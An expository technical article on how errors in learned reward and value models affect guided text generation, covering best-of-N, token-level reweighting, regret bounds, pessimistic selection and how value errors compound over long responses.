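# How errors in learned value models affect the text they guide

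## How a value model guides text generation

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response generated so far. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the prefix before it.

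Developers who want different text from such a model can retrain it, which changes its weights. They can also leave the weights alone and use a second model, which scores text, to influence which tokens or responses they keep. This second approach is called guided generation, and the model whose weights stay the same is called the base model. Guided generation is practical because developers can replace the scorer without changing the base model, and the scorer can be far smaller. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. But the scorer is also a learned model, and its mistakes affect the text in ways that depend on what the score estimates and how the generation procedure uses it.

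### Learning a score from preferences

Developers of general-purpose assistants usually train a reward model on comparisons in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number. This number is meant to estimate the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about, such as human approval or correctness.

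The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training rule from it. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a judge prefers a, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

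loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks as the gap widens in the right direction.

This formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Since each pair shares a prompt, the loss also does not constrain how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

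The standard test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) reports 74.58% for the reward model used in its guidance method. The model disagrees with the labels on about one pair in four, though some of these disagreements probably reflect inconsistent labels.

### Values of unfinished responses

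A reward model scores finished responses, but guiding a response as it is written requires a score for a prefix, the text written so far. The natural choice is the value function, which is the average final reward over all the ways the base model might finish the prefix, weighted by their probability. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and 30 of 100 sampled completions of a half-written solution reach the right answer, the value of that prefix is about 0.3. The value depends on the base model as well as the text, since a stronger model would recover from more bad starts. Computing it exactly is infeasible for long responses because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with length, so developers train a value model to estimate it.

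A process reward model also scores unfinished work. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which score whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the final answer will be correct. A valid algebraic step that is unlikely to lead to the right answer should get a high process score but a low value, while a mistake that the base model usually corrects should get a low process score but a high value.

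Training a value model needs no labels on individual steps. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled many solutions to each training question, marked each 1 or 0 according to its final answer, and copied that mark onto every prefix of the solution. They then fitted a model f by minimising the squared error

(f(prefix) − mark)².

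Setting the derivative to zero for a given prefix shows that the best f equals the average mark of the sampled solutions that start with that prefix. With enough samples, this average approximates the probability of a correct answer. In practice, almost every long prefix occurs only once in the sample, with a mark of 0 or 1, so the fitted model has to generalise from similar prefixes.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, used the same regression with a reward model's score in place of the 0-or-1 mark. They also tried a second training rule, CD-Q, which fits the value of a prefix to the average of the value model's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The reward is used only at the end of a response. CD-Q can learn from existing text, whereas the regression works best on responses sampled from the base model.

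Labels from sampled completions are valid evidence of a step's value but poor evidence of its correctness, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. A scorer trained on 860,000 samples labelled by completions reached an average F1 score of 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5. The F1 score here combines success on faulty and on correct solutions.

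### Ways of using a score

The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N complete responses from the base model without guiding their generation, then returns the one with the highest score. It needs only a reward model but requires N full generations. Mudgal and colleagues applied the same selection during generation. Their method samples K continuations, each a block of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats the process from there. In a test that rewarded length, sampling six candidates per block produced responses about as long as those from best-of-N with 50 complete responses, for the same departure from the base model.

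Exponential reweighting acts on every token. For a prefix s and a candidate next token t, it sets

new probability of t ∝ p(t | s) · exp(λ · V(s + t)),

where p is the base model's probability, V is the value model's estimate for the prefix extended by t, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The factor λ is the guidance strength, and at zero it returns the base model. An ancestor of this rule is Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. Their classifier estimated from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality, and they multiplied each token's probability by that estimate.

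ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, adds w times a reward score to the base model's score for each of the k most likely tokens, then either picks the token with the highest total or samples using the totals. Adding w·r to a log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(w·r), so at temperature 1 the sampling version is exponential reweighting over those k tokens. An important difference is that the score comes from a reward model trained on complete responses but applied here to prefixes. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always taking the most likely token. Increasing the weight raised the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Since the same reward model both guided and measured the text, a conflict between that model and human preferences cannot explain the fall. Tokens that scored well when they were chosen led to finished responses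 that scored worse, and Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward.

Reasoning tasks often call for choices between whole steps. The beam search of Yu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Sample K first steps from the base model and keep the b with the highest values.
2. Extend each survivor in K/b ways and score all the results.
3. Keep the best b again, and repeat until the solutions are complete.
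4. Return the solution with the highest final value.

In this method, the base model generates candidate steps, and the value model's scores alone determine which are chosen. In the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, it solved 78.7% of problems with 20 candidates per step, compared with 11% for ordinary greedy decoding. But once a step is a candidate, a low base-model probability no longer counts against it, even if the value model overrates it.

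Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used tree search to choose each token. Their value model came from PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a value network alongside the language model. This network is normally discarded after training. Before choosing a token, the search runs many simulations. Each one follows tokens with high estimated value, high model probability or few earlier visits, adds new candidates where it stops, evaluates that point with the value model, and updates the average values along its path. The search then typically chooses the token with the most visits. Because those visits depend on averages over many estimates, a single bad estimate has less effect. When steering text towards a positive sentiment, tree search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than plain sampling from the same PPO-trained model.

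Current methods build on these. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still uses ARGS and CD-Q as token-level baselines, along with PARGS, a variant of ARGS with a scorer trained on partial responses. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. In the paper's model-based evaluation, all three token-level methods made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model less helpful but more harmless than it was without guidance. CD-Q performed best of the three, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its being trained to estimate future reward from a prefix.

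### The distribution that guidance aims at

The exponential in these rules comes from an explicit goal: raise the reward without straying far from the base model. Write q for the guided distribution over complete responses and p for the base model's. The goal is to maximise

average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ p),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, and β sets the price of departing from p. The solution is

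q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Sampling from q directly is hard, since Z is a sum over all possible responses.

Exact values remove the difficulty, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of the prefix s. Adding up q over all responses that begin with s gives p(s) · W(s) / Z. Dividing this total for s + t by the total for s gives the probability of the next token:

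q(t | s) = p(t | s) · W(s + t) / W(s).

A program can therefore sample from q one token at a time, using only the base probabilities and W. Multiplying the token probabilities across a whole response y cancels every W term except the first and last, leaving p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. With estimated values, the terms generally don't cancel this way, and the leftover errors can build up as the response gets longer.

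In exponential reweighting, the average has to be taken after the exponential. Zhou and colleagues prove that the right quantity to insert, with λ = 1/β, is β · log W(s), and that the plain average reward used in controlled decoding does not, in general, produce the target distribution. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average rewards are equal, so controlled decoding leaves the base model's odds between the two tokens unchanged. At β = 0.5, W is 2.72 for the first token and 4.19 for the second, so the exact rule multiplies the odds of the second by 1.54. The second token gains because guidance at later tokens can favour the endings with a reward of 1. The controlled decoding rule, from Mudgal and colleagues, is exact for a narrower objective, which weighs reward against divergence separately at each token. When the goal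 is only to sample base-model text that has some yes-or-no property, the right multiplier is the plain probability that the text will have it, as in FUDGE.

### A worked example

Suppose the next token of a reply is either "Yes" or "It", with base probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and exact values, in the β · log W form, of 0.50 and 0.60. At guidance strength 5, the weights are 0.6 · e^2.5 = 7.31 and 0.4 · e^3 = 8.03, so "Yes" has probability 7.31 / 15.34, or 0.48. If the value model overrates "Yes" by 0.05, the weight of "Yes" rises to 0.6 · e^2.75 = 9.39 and its probability to 0.54.

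| Estimated value of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" at strength 5 | Probability of "Yes" at strength 20 | Token with the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (exact) | 0.48 | 0.17 | It |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | It |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | Yes |

An error of δ in one value multiplies that token's odds by e^(λδ). At strength λ = 20, the error of 0.05 doubles the probability of the worse token. A procedure that always picks the token with the higher value would make the same choice despite that error, but an error of 0.12 would reverse its choice.

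### Four kinds of error and their sources

A value model makes a ranking error when it gives the worse of two candidates the higher score. Only ranking errors can change the outcome of best-of-N or beam search, and ranking accuracy measures them directly.

A scale error preserves the order of the candidates but misstates the gaps between their scores. If a value model doubles every gap, exponential reweighting behaves as if the guidance strength were doubled, while best-of-N returns the same response as before. A constant added to the scores of all candidates at one prefix cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. When scores represent probabilities, a calibration test can check for scale errors. Of the prefixes with a predicted success rate of 70%, about 70% should succeed.

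Random noise varies from candidate to candidate without a pattern. It averages out over many candidates, but picking the highest score favors candidates whose noise happens to be positive. If ten equally good responses have scores with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score will exceed its true reward by about 0.15 on average. With a hundred responses, the excess rises to about 0.25, with no gain in quality.

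Systematic error on unfamiliar text occurs when the value model overrates or underrates a whole type of writing that was rare in its training data. More samples of that type do not cancel the error because they share it, and guidance can make it worse by steering towards whatever the model overrates.

These errors have several sources, which don't correspond exactly to the four kinds. One source is label noise. If labellers flip a fixed share of preferences at random, a reward model with plenty of data still learns the right order, but the gaps between its scores are too small. With little data, the flips also disturb the order. Another source is a shortage of data, which makes a model rank new pairs less accurately than the pairs it was trained on. The reward model of Mudgal and colleagues had a ranking accuracy of 0.804 on its training pairs and 0.709 on new ones.

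The choice of model class can also cause errors. Yang and Klein kept their classifiers small to save computation, and a small network may be unable to represent the true value function however much data it is trained on. The Bradley-Terry formula is also restrictive because it gives each response a single score, which cannot represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The last source of error is a mismatch between the text a value model is trained on and the text it scores in use. Mudgal and colleagues' two value models ranked only 63% of the new pairs correctly, well below the reward model used to train them, and they did no better on the reward model's own training pairs. Some of this gap is expected, because the value models were trained to predict average outcomes. But they were also trained on Reddit conversations, while the pairs came from a dataset of assistant dialogues.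 Guidance creates another mismatch, even when the prompts stay the same, because it changes the prefixes that the value model must score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a value model trained only on the base model's text is not guaranteed to be accurate on these prefixes. To address this, they let the guided model write the opening of a response, switch to the base model at a random point, record the final reward, and retrain the value model on the growing collection. Because the base model still writes the endings, the rewards remain valid samples for the value function, while the prefixes become more like those that guided generation will produce.

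## Mathematical results on choosing among complete responses

Retraining a scorer on guided text reduces its errors but does not remove them, so it matters how much a given error can worsen the output. Best-of-N is the easiest method to analyse because it selects only among complete responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) set up the framework that later work has either adopted or disputed.

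### Error, coverage and regret

The framework applies to one prompt at a time. The base model gives each response y a probability p(y). Each response also has a true reward r*(y), between 0 and some maximum R, and a score r̂(y) from the reward model. A selection method can draw responses from the base model and use the score and probability of each one, but not the true reward. The number of draws, N, measures the computation the method uses.

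Huang and colleagues measure the quality of the reward model by its mean squared error on the base model's own text:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over responses drawn from p.

An error on a response that the base model almost never writes adds almost nothing to ε². Regret measures the quality of a selection method. It is the average true reward of a comparison policy π minus the average true reward of the method's output. A policy here is any rule for producing responses, including an ideal one that nobody could run in practice.

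The last ingredient is coverage, which they express as a coefficient:

C(π) = average of π(y) / p(y) over responses drawn from π.

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If π is the base model, C is 1. If π draws only from the best 1% of the base model's responses, C is 100.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects these quantities. For any policy π,

average of |r̂(y) − r*(y)| under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

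If a policy draws only from a favoured 1% of responses, the average error on those responses can thus be ten times ε. This is the basic reason a reward model can be accurate on ordinary text but inaccurate on the text it is used to select.

### A lower limit on regret for every method

Some regret is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a problem with mean squared error at most ε² and a comparison policy with coefficient at most C for which

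regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

A small example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the base model's responses have a true reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. One other response, with probability 0.001, has a score of 1. Its true reward could be 1, or it could be 0, in which case ε² is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. The scores and probabilities are the same in both cases, so any method must return the rare response with the same probability, a. If its true reward is 1, the method loses 0.5 · (1 − a) against a policy that always returns it. If its true reward is 0, the method loses 0.5 · a against a policy that never does. For any a, at least one of these losses is 0.25 or more. The formula gives the same number, since the policy that always returns the rare response has a coefficient of 1,000 and ¼ · √(1,000 × 0.001) = 0.25.

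The limit does not depend on the number of draws, so extra computation cannot get below it. Developers can lower it with a better reward model or with a base model that already writes good responses more often. Cutting either the squared error or the coverage coefficient to a quarter of its value halves the limit. The limit also depends on how demanding the comparison policy is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.05 against a policy with C = 16 and 0.25 against one with C = 400.

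This is a worst-case result because the proof places the reward model's errors exactly where the selection method and the comparison policy differ. A real reward model's errors may fall elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure, which would make their bounds conservative.

### The two terms of the best-of-N bound

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. Writing ≲ for "at most, up to a constant factor", and provided N is at least of order C · log(R/ε), it is

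regret ≲ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows. It reflects the risk that none of the N candidates is as good as what the comparison policy would produce, a risk that would exist even with a perfect reward model.

The second term grows with N and comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N · p(y). The method therefore increases any response's probability by at most a factor of N, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. Replacing C with N in the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives √(N · ε²).

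If the rare response in the earlier example is bad, best-of-N still returns it whenever it appears among the candidates, because it has the top score. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which rises with N.

| Candidates N | Chance of returning the bad response | √(N · ε²), with ε² = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.24 |

Every row uses the same reward model. It would misorder only the pairs that include the bad response, about 0.2% of random pairs of base-model responses, so an ordinary ranking test could easily miss the fault. But with 5,000 candidates, the fault causes the bad response to be selected almost every time.

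The bad response has an error of 1, so the middle column is also the average error in the returned score. At N = 10 this error is 0.01, well below the limit of 0.10. At N = 1,000 it is 0.63, against a limit of 1.00. At N = 5,000 the limit exceeds the whole range of rewards, so it is uninformative. The limit is closest to the actual error when the overrated response has a probability of about 1/N. N draws would usually miss a much rarer response, and the same ε² would allow only a smaller overrating of a much more common one.

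The best choice of N balances the two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms and setting R to 1, the balance comes at

N ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3), with regret of order (C · ε²)^(1/3).

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives N = 100, where the search term and the error term are each 0.1. At N = 10,000, the search term falls to 0.001 but the error term rises to 1. The universal limit, √(C · ε²), is about 0.03, so the rate for best-of-N is noticeably worse. Making ε ten times smaller lowers the universal limit tenfold but the best-of-N bound only by a factor of about 4.6.

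Huang and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve the slower rate, because for every N there are problems with good coverage on which the regret of best-of-N is at least of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The balance point also differs from prompt to prompt, and a developer usually cannot find it for each one. Experiments have measured the resulting rise and fall in quality as N increases.

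Best-of-N does better under a stricter form of coverage. Let C∞ be the largest value of π(y)/p(y) over all responses, whereas C is the average. The search term then shrinks exponentially, as R · exp(−N/C∞), so a much smaller N is enough. With N of order C∞ · log(R/ε), the regret is of order √(C∞ · ε² · log(R/ε)), which has the same dependence on ε as the universal limit, apart from the logarithm.

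Questions with right and wrong answers fit this case. If the base model is right 5% of the time, a policy that draws only from its right answers makes each one 20 times as likely. The average and the maximum are then equal, and best-of-N is close to optimal with a well-chosen N. When quality varies by degrees, as in an essay, a good comparison policy may favour a few responses far more than others, and C∞ can be exponentially large while C stays small.

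### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, increasing N widens the search but also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence on which response is chosen. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates these effects. N controls only the amount of computation, and a second parameter, β, controls how cautiously the algorithm uses the reward model's scores.

The algorithm aims at the distribution q that maximises

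average score under q − β · (C(q) − 1)/2.

The quantity (C(q) − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence of q from the base model, in the scaling that Huang and colleagues use. Since C(q) determines how large the average error under q can be, the penalty discounts scores according to how far they might mislead. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of discounting pessimism. The solution is

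q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where c is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below the cutoff get no probability, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

The algorithm samples from this distribution approximately:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights w = max(0, (score − c)/β) average exactly 1 over the N responses. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
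3. Compute M = (R − c)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw N more responses and consider them in turn, accepting each one with probability w/M.
5. Return the first accepted response. If the algorithm accepts none, return one further draw from the base model.

In the example with the bad response, take R = 1 and β = 0.1. The average score is 0.5005, so the cutoff approaches 0.4005 as the number of draws grows. An ordinary response has weight 0.995, and the bad one has weight 5.995. The algorithm accepts about one candidate in six and returns the bad response about 0.6% of the time. Raising N makes the estimate of the cutoff more accurate but does not change that rate. With large N, best-of-N would return the bad response almost every time.

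The formal guarantee is

regret ≲ √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β,

once N is at least of order R/β, up to a logarithm. N does not appear on the right-hand side, so the guarantee holds for every larger N. More draws only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution whose exposure to error β has already limited. Actual performance can still decline with N if the algorithm did better than its guarantee at first, but it cannot fall below the guaranteed level. If β = √(ε²/C), all three terms equal √(C · ε²), which matches the universal limit up to a constant.

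The straight-line weight is essential to this result. Exponential reweighting of complete responses can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), while the chi-squared rule can multiply it by only about R/β. In the example with β = 0.05, the exponential rule gives the bad response a probability of 96%, compared with 1.1% under the chi-squared rule. The two penalties are on different scales, so using the same β does not make them equally strong, but the exponential rule is much more sensitive to one extreme score. Huang and colleagues also cite their earlier proof that exponential reweighting can miss the optimal rate for every choice of β.

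To set β correctly, a developer must know both ε² and C for the prompt, and neither is normally available. Estimating ε² requires true rewards for a sample of the base model's responses, and C depends on the policy the developer hopes to match. Best-of-N would miss the optimal rate even if both were known. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a range of β values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning. Those tests mostly used questions with right or wrong answers, and the two methods often performed about equally, as one would expect from the result for C∞.

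The algorithm also requires more computation than best-of-N. It needs on the order of R · √C/ε draws to reach the optimal rate, whereas the best N for best-of-N grows only as ε^(−2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that any method with the optimal rate needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws.

Caution can also reduce quality. If the rare response in the example were excellent, the algorithm with β = 0.1 would still return it only 0.6% of the time, while best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), favouring typical responses in this way is too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proves that whether caution is better depends on the distribution of scores. When extremely high scores are very rare (a light tail), a method should favour the highest-scoring responses, as best-of-N does, and when they are more common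 (a heavy tail), it should be pessimistic.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Majority

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary base-model response, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. With a fixed λ and a very large N, it approaches exponential reweighting of complete responses. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model is at most

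log( N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−λR)) ).

This limit never exceeds λR, however large N becomes, while the corresponding limit for best-of-N is log N.

Their regret bounds replace the mean squared error with a version that gives more weight to large errors as λ increases. In the bad-response example, this measure is 0.001 at λ = 0 and about 0.03 at λ = 5. For best-of-N, the limiting case, it is the largest squared error on any response, which is 1. The bound for soft best-of-N has an additional term of log(C)/λ, where C is the coverage coefficient for always choosing a truly best response. For very large N, this bound is below the one for best-of-N when the reduction in the error term is larger than the added term. Because both are upper bounds, this does not prove that soft best-of-N performs better on any particular problem. Its performance also depends heavily on λ. With many candidates, it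 returns the bad response about 1.2% of the time at λ = 5 but 96% of the time at λ = 20.

In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter base model, Aminian and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the damage at large N when the reward model was weak.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, use the frequency of an answer as a check on its score. Their method can submit k answers, and only the best one counts. It draws N responses, discards every answer whose share of the draws is below a threshold, and submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. If there is a single best answer y*, the coefficient C is 1/p(y*), and the threshold is 3/(4C). If the base model gives the right answer 10% of the time, the method discards every answer with a share below 7.5%.

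The threshold works because a common answer cannot have a huge error without raising the mean squared error. With enough draws, the surviving answers almost certainly have a probability of at least 1/(4C). As p(y) times the squared error at y cannot exceed ε², the error on each survivor is at most 2 · √(C · ε²). Di and colleagues' full bound on regret is of order

(error at the best answer) + √(C · ε²/k),

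apart from a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. They prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Plain majority voting has no such guarantee, since it fails whenever enough wrong answers are more common than the right one, even if the scores are perfect.

Setting the threshold for Best-of-Majority requires knowing how often the base model gives the best answer, which is close to knowing how hard the question is. The method also needs answers that recur. Di and colleagues grouped solutions by their final mathematical answer, but essays can't be grouped this way because two are almost never identical. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 500 draws per problem and one submitted answer, best-of-N scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold.

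### Why win rate changes the verdict

All these bounds measure success by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, the probability that the selected response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They also replace squared error with a pairwise error, e, the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random base-model responses is better. Ties aside, e is one minus the reward model's ranking accuracy on such pairs.

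Their bound for best-of-N again has a search term and an error term. Let E(M) be the share of the comparison policy's probability that would be lost if no response could have more than M times its base probability. Then

loss in win rate ≲ N · e · log(1/e) + E(N / log(1/e)).

Sriraman and Block prove that, for any selection method, some problem produces a loss of at least the order of M · e + E(M), with M chosen to minimise that sum. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this limit. They say the match holds up to constant factors, although the two formulas also differ by a logarithm. The proof of the limit assumes that every individual response has probability zero, which is a reasonable idealisation for long text.

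The conclusion changes because a rare response can greatly affect average reward but has very little effect on win rate. Suppose 999 in 1,000 responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and one in 1,000 has a reward of 1. A policy that always finds the exceptional response has an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 99.95%. A policy that draws from the top 1% of the ordinary responses has an average reward of just under 0.1 but a win rate of 99.4%. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-N rely on rare responses with large rewards, so they largely disappear when policies are judged by win rate.

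The two papers are compatible because they also make different assumptions about the reward model. Doubling every score leaves the pairwise error unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Tiny errors can also reverse the order of many nearly equal responses while leaving the squared error close to zero. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward. A developer who knows only a reward model's ranking accuracy therefore cannot bound how much average reward selection will lose.

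Overoptimization is still possible under the win rate, because the error term grows with N. In the bad-response example, best-of-1,000 has a true win rate of about 18%, compared with 50% for unguided sampling. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. With M = 20 and 10,000 draws, this method picks at random from the 500 highest-scoring responses and returns the bad response about 2% of the time, roughly as often as best-of-20. The upper bound on the loss is of order E(M) + M · e + 1/N, which does not get worse as N increases. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where this stability is unnecessary.

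They also prove that, even with the best β, the chi-squared distribution behind InferenceTimePessimism can have a loss in win rate any number of times larger than that of the top-N/M rule, depending on the problem. The chi-squared rule uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, while both the win rate and the top-N/M rule depend only on their order.

Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is often the more natural goal, because developers train reward models on comparisons and rarely observe the true reward as a number. That argument is strong for chat or creative writing, where people can say which of two replies they prefer but not by how much. It is weaker where a few failures are very harmful. A dangerous reply and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss, so a method that gives dangerous advice once in 100 replies loses at most about one percentage point of win rate as a result.

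A win rate also means little if it is measured with the reward model itself. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), which counts a tie as a full win, best-of-N reaches a win rate of N/(N + 1) by the learned score, even on problems where its regret in true reward grows as √(N · ε²). In the bad-response example, with ties again counted as half a win, best-of-1,000 wins about 82% of the time by the learned score but only 18% by the true reward.

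Public benchmarks often compare a model's replies with those of a different, stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their results to this case, assuming that no response is more than L times as likely under the other model as under the base model. The error term in the best-of-N bound is then L times larger. If the other model is much stronger, L could be enormous, because that model would regularly write responses that the base model almost never produces.

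## Mathematical results on guiding one token at a time

Unlike best-of-N, exponential reweighting uses its scorer at every token, so the value model's errors can affect each of the 1,000 choices that produce a 1,000-token response. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse how these errors combine. The target q(y) is again proportional to p(y) times a final weight τ(y). This weight can be exp(r(y)/β), as before, or 1 for responses that have a given property and 0 for the rest. The exact value W(s) is the average final weight over the base model's continuations of the prefix s.

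### Why errors build up with length

With exact values, the token probabilities multiply out to q because every value except the first and last cancels. A learned value model supplies estimates Ŵ instead. To make the token probabilities at a prefix s sum to one, the program divides by the total

N(s) = sum over tokens t of p(t | s) · Ŵ(s + t).

This total is a second estimate of the value of s, built from the estimates one token later. Multiplying the token probabilities over a whole response gives

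q̂(y) = p(y) · Ŵ(y) / N(empty prefix) × product of Ŵ(s)/N(s),

where the product runs over all the unfinished prefixes of y except the empty one. A prefix whose two estimates agree contributes a factor of 1. A 1% disagreement contributes a factor of 1.01, and a thousand such factors multiply to about 21,000.

Suppose every estimate is within a factor κ of the exact value. A single choice is then fairly safe, since the odds between two tokens can be wrong by a factor of at most κ². For a response of H tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the guided distribution and the target is at most H · √(2 log κ). This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For κ = 1.1, the bound is uninformative for responses of three or more tokens because it exceeds 1.

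### An overrated letter

Their first example shows how much damage errors in the value model can do. The base model writes strings of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the goal is to sample from the strings that contain no c. The exact value of a prefix without c is the probability that the base model finishes the string without writing c, which is 2/3 raised to the number of letters still to come. A prefix that contains c has value 0. Exact guidance therefore chooses a and b with probability 0.5 each at every position.

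Suppose the value model overrates every prefix ending in the letter a by a factor of 1.1 and is exact everywhere else. The letter c still never appears, but the probability of a becomes 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.524 at every step.

| Length H | Average number of a's in the target | Average number under guidance | Standard deviation of the number | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
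| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H. At 10,000 letters the surplus is almost five standard deviations, so counting the a's distinguishes a guided string from a target string nearly every time.

All the guided strings still satisfy the constraint, so guidance works for a developer who needs just one string without c. But a developer who needs a representative sample gets a badly skewed one. At 10,000 letters, a string with exactly 5,000 a's is about 85,000 times less likely under guidance than in the target. More than half of the target's probability lies on strings that are underrepresented by at least that factor, so drawing a few more samples would not correct the skew.

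The distances in the table would be the same if chance decided, separately for each prefix, whether a or b was overrated. The text would then contain too many overrated letters instead of too many a's. So random noise that would average out over many candidates does not average out along a single response.

For small errors, the distance in this example is roughly 0.2 · ε · √H, where ε is the relative overrating and H is the number of letters. At 10,000 letters, the distance stays below 0.05 only if ε is at most about 0.25%.

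### Correct values that arrive one token late

In the second example, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s in the response, and β is 1/H. The final weight is then e raised to the number of 1s, and the target assigns 1 a probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.731 at each position. For every prefix, the value model returns the exact value of that prefix without its last token.

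When the program compares the two possible next tokens, both extended prefixes receive the same estimate, which is the exact value of the prefix they share. Guidance has no effect, so the program samples from the base model and the average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.731, whatever the length.

Each estimate is nevertheless within a factor of 2 of the exact value. On 100-token prefixes from the base model, the logarithms of the estimate and the exact value have a correlation of 0.995, because they differ only in the contribution of one token. This model would score nearly perfectly on a test that compared values across unrelated prefixes. But guidance depends on the difference in value between prefixes that differ only in the last token, and here the model's estimates contain no information about that difference.

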